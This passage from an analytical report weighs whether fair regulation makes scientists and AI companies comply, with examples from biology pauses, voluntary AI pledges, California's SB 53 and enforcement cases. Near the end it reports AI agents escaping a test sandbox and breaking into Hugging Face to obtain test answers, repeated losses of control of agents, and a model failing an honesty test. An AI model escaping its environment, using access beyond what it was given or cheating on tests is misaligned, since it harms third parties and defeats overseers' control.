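| Moratorium on some recombinant-DNA work, 1974–75 | Eleven American biologists, in a public letter | Colleagues' opinion | No publicly known breach | The Asilomar conference proposed safety rules instead |
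| NIH recombinant-DNA guidelines, 1976 | NIH, building on Asilomar | Loss of NIH grants | Mostly, with some known breaches | NIH loosened them in stages from 1978 |
| Pause on H5N1 transmission research, 2012–13 | 39 influenza researchers | Colleagues' opinion, with governments watching | No publicly known breach | The researchers ended it after a year |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | US government | No new federal money | Funded projects stopped, apart from some that NIH exempted | Case-by-case review replaced it |
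| High-risk research policy, 2025–26 | White House | Suspension or loss of federal money | Too early to say | Still in force |

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with it, including some that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, and that a few experiments should wait.

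Berg recalled that all scientists had observed the moratorium. It lasted only seven months, covered experiments that few laboratories could do, and gave scientists time to find out whether the danger was real. Biologists also had reason to fear that politicians would intervene if scientists didn't restrain themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976, and Congress considered several bills in 1977.

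The guidelines that followed were more demanding, and a race to clone the insulin gene soon tested whether scientists would follow them. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. It destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A rival Harvard team flew to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978 to comply with the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment without his university's approval. He lost his post as head of department and some of his NIH funding.

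The second voluntary stoppage came after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 they and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to a year. The two teams gave up less than it might seem, because they had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and they published them during the pause. The researchers bound by the pause also decided when to end it, which gave them much more control than the voice that Tyler's theory calls for. When they declared it over, they said that colleagues with American funding should still wait for the government's new rules.

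### Rules that came with the money

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Some scientists had campaigned for tighter limits, while others thought the pause would delay work on vaccines and surveillance. Opponents of the pause who had federal grants had little choice but to comply, because the government could withhold the money.

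Withholding money is less effective once a project is under way. In 2016 NIH let the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance continue bat-coronavirus research with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on the condition that it stop and tell NIH at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, but not until January 2025.

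President Trump ordered a wider stoppage in May 2025. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review research that might fall into them. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals are covered. If funded work turns out to be dangerous, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

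Many scientists dislike the policy. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

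The policy could become a good test of whether scientists evade rules they think unfair, because it leaves them room to do so. It covers an experiment only if the experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences", and the scientist who wants to do the experiment is the first to judge whether it could. A sceptical virologist could decide that it couldn't, much as a doctor can decide that a study is quality improvement rather than research. The review body may audit up to a quarter of such denials each year, so there is a real risk of exposure. The ban doesn't cover private laboratories that take no federal money.

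### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to try this until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also forbade it. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, so the norm he broke was among the most widely accepted in biology.

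He Jiankui went ahead despite that consensus. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some advised him against it, but none raised the alarm publicly. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

When a rule exists to prevent a single irreversible act, even one offender among many thousands of scientists is a poor record, though it would be an excellent one for a speed limit. Where one violation can do great harm, someone has to watch for it even if almost everyone complies.

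### Why the pauses held

The simplest explanation for the success of the two voluntary stoppages is that they were short and scientists gave up little by complying. They were also hard to break in secret, because an academic biologist gains little from an experiment without publishing it. The need to publish doesn't restrain a company that can sell a product without explaining how it made it.

Legitimacy may have helped persuade biologists to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. Prominent biologists such as Joshua Lederberg and James Watson argued against formal restrictions at Asilomar, but opponents did not openly defy the result. Companies that took no NIH money also generally said they would follow the guidelines. This suggests that fear of losing grants was not the only reason for compliance. However, companies also had good reason to discourage Congress from legislating, and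 nobody surveyed the scientists about why they complied.

Funding probably decided whether scientists followed the longer and more expensive rules. The 2014 pause stopped work that many of the affected researchers thought should continue, and their respect for the government can hardly explain why they complied.

Helping to make a rule may well increase scientists' sense of duty to follow it. But it also lets them choose a rule they can live with, so it can lower *g* while raising *d*. The H5N1 researchers paused for a year after finishing their most contentious experiments. It is much harder to say whether they would have respected a pause they had written themselves if it had begun a year earlier, before either team had a result.

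## Can an AI company regard a rule as legitimate?

Drivers, taxpayers and scientists mostly decide for themselves whether to obey a rule. In an AI company, one person may negotiate with the regulator while another sets the launch date and a third runs the safety test. Tyler's theory is about beliefs, so if it applies to companies at all, it has to work through people like these. The argument that it does apply has three premises and a conclusion:

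1. When a regulator makes and applies a rule fairly, the people who deal with the regulator come to believe that it is entitled to make the rule.
2. Those people influence what the company does.
3. They can act on their belief even when competition and investors push the other way.
4. So fair rules make AI companies more likely to comply.

The conclusion needs all three premises to be true of the same company at the same time.

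### Inspectors and nursing-home directors

Researchers who tracked the same people's views of the police over time found weak evidence for the first premise. The nursing-home study is more relevant to companies because the inspectors and directors dealt with each other directly. Teams of two or more inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, then met the staff to discuss their ratings. Inspectors returned to 341 homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months, so Makkai and Braithwaite could test whether fair treatment was associated with improvement.

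Directors' overall rating of the inspectors' fairness correlated with their satisfaction with the inspection programme at 0.54. Their homes' compliance ratings correlated with satisfaction at only 0.01 for the first inspection and 0.15 for the second. Like the defendants in Chicago's traffic court, the directors cared more about how the authority treated them than about what it decided. This supports the first premise, although being satisfied with a regulator isn't the same as thinking it has a right to decide.

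The study gives less support to the conclusion. Among the 192 homes in the main analysis, neither perceived fairness nor the penalties directors expected significantly predicted improvement. Each extra point on the ten-point fairness scale was associated with meeting 0.15 more of the 31 standards, but the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so a useful effect remains possible. Homes improved more when their inspectors regularly praised staff.

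One element of fairness, which Makkai and Braithwaite call "control", did predict improvement. They measured it by asking directors whether inspectors had let them put their point of view, had taken notice of it, and had changed the ratings as a result. The last question goes beyond voice to influence over the decision itself. Makkai and Braithwaite think it unlikely that directors simply talked inspectors into better ratings, because inspectors who rated the same homes independently agreed almost perfectly. A more serious problem is that directors answered these questions after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners.

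*Managing in the Regulatory Thicket*, a study of American nursing homes, bears on the second premise. It found that quality of care improved with managers' belief that regulation was legitimate, after accounting for the homes' past performance. The belief of the person in charge may therefore affect what an organisation does, though the effect may also run the other way, with managers thinking better of the rules when their homes are improving.

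### Whose belief counts

A nursing home has one director who oversees almost everything, whereas an AI company divides the work among groups, each with its own chances to follow a safety rule or get around it.

| Group | What it decides | What respect for the regulator could change |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Launch dates, budgets and whether to sign a voluntary code | Whether the rule is a fixed requirement or one more cost to weigh |
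| Lawyers | What the rule requires | Whether they read an unclear duty broadly or as narrowly as they can defend |
| Safety staff | Which tests to run and what to report | Whether they look hard for dangerous behaviour or stop at the minimum |
| Engineers | How to carry out tests and build safeguards | Whether they cut corners that nobody will notice |

Lawyers and policy staff probably have the most contact with a regulator, so fair treatment should affect their beliefs most. But they can usually only advise, and an executive who meets the regulator twice a year will likely base their opinion of it on what subordinates report.

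Executives' beliefs probably matter most. *Testing the Influence of Various "Licenses" in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Rorie, 2013) cites a finding by Gunningham and his colleagues that companies under the same outside pressures often respond differently, depending on their top managers' attitudes. Rorie's own survey of business people found mixed support for the influence of outside pressures and more support for the influence of costs and benefits. In *Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime* (2002), managers and trainee managers said they would be more willing to break the law if a supervisor ordered them to, and less willing if the firm had a working compliance programme.

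That last result suggests a way for a company to treat a rule as legitimate even if some of its employees don't believe it is. For Raz, someone who accepts an authority stops weighing up whether to do each thing it requires. Executives can build the same habit into a release process by blocking every launch until the required safety test is complete and not letting anyone at the launch meeting argue about whether the test is worthwhile. The company will then behave as if it accepted the regulator's authority, even if half the people at the meeting despise the regulator. The process can outlast the executives who set it up, but their successors can also abolish it.

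### Employees who respect their employer

Tyler has also studied employees, and his results appear at first to strongly support the second premise. In an article for NYU's Stern School of Business, he and Steven Blader describe two surveys. The first covered 540 employees of a division of a multinational bank, from clerks to managers. Respondents said how often they followed the rules, how often they followed them when nobody would know, and how often they neglected them. Perceived legitimacy and a sense that the company shared the employee's values together had more influence on rule-following than the chance of detection and its consequences.

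The second survey covered 4,430 employees across the United States, and 831 supervisors also rated their employees' conduct, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*. In the employees' own answers, legitimacy and shared values again mattered more for following rules unobserved and for not breaking them, but monitoring and its consequences mattered more for ordinary compliance. The supervisors' ratings help check whether employees overstate their own good conduct, but supervisors can't rate what employees do unobserved.

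The authority in these surveys is the employer, not the state. They measured legitimacy partly by whether respondents agreed that "disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". An engineer who strongly agrees will run a safety test when the boss asks for it, but will also be slow to object when the boss says to skip it. Respect for an employer therefore makes employees more likely to do whatever the employer wants, even if it breaks the law.

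Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, acknowledges this limit. He assumes that a company's leaders want their employees to follow the rules, and sets aside cases where leaders create an unethical climate for their own profit. He suggests that the same arguments apply to leaders' own obedience to the law, which may be true, but surveys of employees can't show it. These results suggest that treating staff fairly will help an AI company carry out a regulator's rule if its executives accept the rule, but they give no reason to expect that the executives will accept it.

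### The price of restraint

Even executives who think a rule is legitimate may find it too expensive to follow. Suppose a required test delays a launch by a month. If every competitor has to wait too, the delay costs the company $20 million. If a rival launches first and keeps the customers, the delay costs $100 million. The expected penalty for skipping the test is $10 million, and the executives respect the regulator enough to give up another $30 million rather than disobey it. They will wait if the delay costs $20 million but not if it costs $100 million, even though they respect the regulator equally in both cases.

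A regulator that holds every competitor to the same rule keeps the cost close to the lower figure. Consistent treatment can therefore increase compliance even among executives who don't care about fairness.

People who have recently left frontier companies describe this pressure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate to the pressure on it. He also thought that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company but replied publicly that Coxon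 was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, published about two weeks after he left, Joe Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He adds that companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to hold back together, so executives might not be able to arrange restraint among themselves even if they all wanted it.

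These people chose to leave, and they may see the pressure as stronger than those who stayed do. They are also talking mainly about the pace of the whole race, and slowing down by a year is a much bigger sacrifice than finishing a two-week test. Their accounts are good evidence that belief in a danger is not enough to make a company stop. They are weaker evidence on whether respect for a regulator could make it comply with a rule that is easy to follow.

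### Refusing, reporting and leaving

Staff can change what a company does without persuading its executives. An engineer who refuses to launch an untested model makes breaking the rule slower and more expensive, which lowers *g*. One who would report the breach raises *p*. If skilled staff are hard to replace, the risk that they will resign adds a further cost. Executives who care only about money might then comply because their employees think the rule is legitimate.

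All three are risky for the employee, and reporting may be the riskiest. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the facts of that case, colleagues who hear about it may hesitate to talk to outsiders. Refusing is less effective if someone else will do the work, and Benton describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people would take their places.

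The resignation that Bot Mutiny reports was David Robinson's, in October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, so he was the kind of employee who would carry out a reporting rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time to be careful. He wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

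None of these departures is a clear case of someone defending a regulator's authority. Robinson, Benton and Coxon objected to danger, haste and culture, and these objections are closer to personal morality than to perceived legitimacy. Coxon came nearest to an argument about legitimacy when he said that private companies should not be making this decision alone, but he was questioning his employer's authority.

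On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2026) called on more people to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He agreed that staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

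If the people who answer such a call are those most willing to refuse or report, the companies will find it easier to break rules afterwards. The regulator also loses its contacts. Of the 341 Australian nursing homes that inspectors visited twice, 103 changed their director between visits, and the inspectors lost any trust they had built with the previous directors.

Leaving can also help. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, where he could make it harder for companies to hide problems. People who leave can also warn the public and lawmakers more freely. Bengio may well be right that staying does little to slow the race. But insiders are harder to replace when it comes to compliance with a particular rule, because they may be the only people who know that a test never took place.

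### If companies only calculate

On the opposing view, none of this matters much, because a company follows rules when doing so is profitable. Executives may have consciences, but investors can replace them if following their consciences costs the company too much money. The 2002 survey experiment also found that managers were more willing to commit a crime when it would improve their firm's position against competitors.

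The nursing home evidence gave little support to a strict version of this view. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives and checked official records of their homes' compliance. They found partial support for the idea that homes comply better when their chief executives expect the authorities to detect violations, but the likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. Someone who cares only about penalties should worry about detection only because it may lead to punishment. Defenders of the view can add embarrassment, reputation and self-respect to the calculation, but a version that includes every motive is no longer an alternative to Tyler's theory.

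On a more positive view, frontier AI regulation suits procedural justice theory unusually well, because a regulator that deals with the same few companies for years has much longer to earn their respect than a police officer at a roadblock. Rorie and colleagues concluded that legitimacy matters only when managers have direct contact with regulators. But frequent contact also makes it easier for companies to bargain with a regulator or capture it, and better relations may not improve compliance. Large Dutch companies that got on well with their tax authority did not clearly file more accurate returns.

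The two views make different predictions about what would happen if one thing changed while the rules, inspections and fines stayed the same.

| Change | If companies only calculate | If legitimacy also matters |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator begins to hear companies' objections and answer them | Compliance stays the same | Compliance rises, especially where nobody can check |
| A chief executive who distrusts the regulator replaces one who respected it | Compliance stays the same | Compliance falls |
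| Safety staff who respect the regulator leave | Compliance falls only if executives had feared that they would refuse, report or resign | Compliance falls even if they would never have confronted anyone, because their successors do the work less carefully |
| A rival speeds up | Compliance falls once the gain from violation exceeds the expected penalty | Compliance falls only once the gain also exceeds what respect for the rule is worth to those in charge |

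A change of chief executive would be the easiest of these to observe from outside, but it would be a poor experiment, since investors often appoint a new one because they want the company to change in other ways too.

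## How have AI companies behaved under voluntary and binding safety rules?

Until the end of 2025, most of American AI companies' safety commitments were voluntary. In January 2026, a California law made the largest developers legally accountable for following their own safety frameworks, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the EU's AI Act. Comparing how companies behaved before and after those dates is the closest available test of voluntary against binding rules, but most of the evidence is what companies chose to publish about themselves.

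### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed, for instance, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to publish what their models could and couldn't do, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model.) The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did.

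In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim extract. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the extract described. Leaks and press reports didn't count, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

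The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, and companies that signed early tended to score higher than those that signed late. Peer norms might explain this, but the Forum's members are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write reports. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

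These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, because a description would help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Scores can also be too high, since a company could earn a point by describing a practice that its engineers didn't follow.

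Even if companies had kept every pledge, that would not show that the pledges had changed their behavior. Because breaking a pledge carries no penalty, keeping one that left a company worse off overall would count as voluntary compliance. But a company that sells AI to businesses has commercial reasons to test its models and explain their limits, so it might have done both without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report in future what they changed because of a pledge.

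### Promises in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Publishing a framework was the easiest of these commitments to meet and to check, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not done so about 18 months later.

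The other twelve companies published frameworks that vary a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Low marks are unsurprising in a field this young, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The frameworks' vagueness matters more here than their low scores, because many say that a company "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, which is not a commitment it could break.

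xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did commit itself to a number. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts that it published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

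Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has made several of the allegations against AI companies, so her article is partly advocacy. But if her facts are right, this is among the clearest breaches from the voluntary period. xAI had written the rule itself a week earlier, and it was precise enough for anyone to apply.

Most cases are harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists.

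### Changing the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their accounts of the revisions, the companies did not identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if vague mentions count. They left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

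A language model did the first round of coding, and no human coder worked independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages need replication. A weaker commitment also isn't always worse, since a company may learn that a test it promised to run is useless. But a company that had learned this would have every reason to say so, and companies mentioned weakenings less than any other kind of change, which counts against that explanation.

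Anthropic has been more open than most AI companies about revisions to its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It publishes marked-up copies that show every change. The original policy made "if-then" commitments to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't implement the required safeguards.

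Gallagher's article quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. The article also quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's point applies to any rule that takes effect only when a company's own tests show a danger, because the more the company would lose by stopping, the more tempted it is to conclude that the danger isn't there yet.

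According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competition.

For the Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

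| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

OpenAI's C and the 83% that Wang and colleagues gave it measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a decline. Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own promises, while the Index compared them with what its reviewers thought safety required, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still get a C. The Index also gives some credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so its grades partly reflect whether a company shares the institute's outlook.

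A company may still show restraint after weakening its written promises. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

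The delay is poor evidence of perceived legitimacy, even though it appears to go beyond compliance, because Anthropic was not deferring to anyone. Its executives' own values can lead them to oppose an authority as well as to act before one requires it. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company had earlier lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

### What the law added

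California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). Its heaviest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

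The company must also:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- avoid materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework;
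- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report problems, and not punish them for reporting.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise. This makes it hard to test Tyler's theory on this law, because respect for the legislature and agreement with the rule predict nearly the same behaviour when a company writes its own rule. Someone who thinks California has no right to regulate AI may still follow a framework that they wrote and believe in.

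Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the means to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation, so for now the approach relies more on trust than on verification. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That may be too optimistic, given how much pressure Karnofsky described inside a company that faced no legal penalty.

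The EU's AI Act goes further. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which sets criteria that a framework must meet. They must also send the framework and each update to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines, as the technology site The Next Web reported that month.

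| | Voluntary pledges | SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the framework promises | The company | The company, on topics the law lists | The company, within criteria the code sets |
| Who can check | No one has the power to | The attorney general can investigate, but no audit is required | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

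### One document for the law and another for everything else

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic could therefore drop the policy's commitment to pause two months later without changing the framework that the state could enforce. Zhu found that the framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic lists what changed each time, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list.

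OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

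The deterrence account predicts this split. Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, every extra promise in the enforceable document adds risk, so a careful lawyer will advise moving the ambitious ones elsewhere. A company can do this without holding the law in contempt. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, and its executives may sincerely think that California is entitled to regulate them while its lawyers give the state as little as possible to enforce.

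### The first allegation

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

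OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safety report published with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

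OpenAI wrote this rule, so an honest misreading is a weaker defence than it would be for most rules, although the people who drafted the rule may not have been those who approved the release. Whatever the drafters meant, OpenAI explained its reading only when it released the model, when the other reading would have delayed the release. Both sides would have benefited if a regulator or court could have settled the meaning beforehand, but SB 53 created no procedure for this.

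Google faced a similar complaint that month. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". An updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety checks. A week after the Deep Think update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google may have done the tests on time and published the results a week late, which would be a less serious breach than not testing at all.

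### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test.

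No one at OpenAI ordered the attack, but how the company ran the test and what it told people afterwards bear on compliance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models for the experiments, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

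*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other kinds of harm count only on a catastrophic scale, such as a billion dollars of damage, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

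OpenAI nevertheless announced the break-in on 21 July and later published a detailed report. This was more than SB 53 required, but Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Incidents that only OpenAI could see are better evidence of its willingness to disclose. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Danish taxpayers were also less forthcoming about income that no one else reported, though they were legally required to declare it and OpenAI may not have been required to publish these incidents.

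In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its mind, but a company that has just had a public accident will want to look responsible. It will also have to pay for better precautions anyway, and would prefer its competitors to have to pay for them too.

### Risk ratings that never appeared

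The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to rate each new model on a three-tier scale for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no such ratings in the reports for the next three major releases, a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

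This allegation seems stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on how one reads a sentence. SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of the risk assessments it makes under its framework, so anyone can look for them. OpenAI published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says the framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk that the agents had demonstrated in July.

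OpenAI seems to have followed the framework it wrote for its own use more closely than the one it wrote for the law. If legal force alone produced compliance, it should have followed the legal one more closely. Perhaps the company's safety staff organise their work around the Preparedness Framework and regard the other document as the lawyers' responsibility, but this is only a guess. OpenAI may also have made the ratings without publishing them.

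### Lawsuits and investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He sued under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take away profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties on each of the two OpenAI defendants of $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

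The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted letters, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

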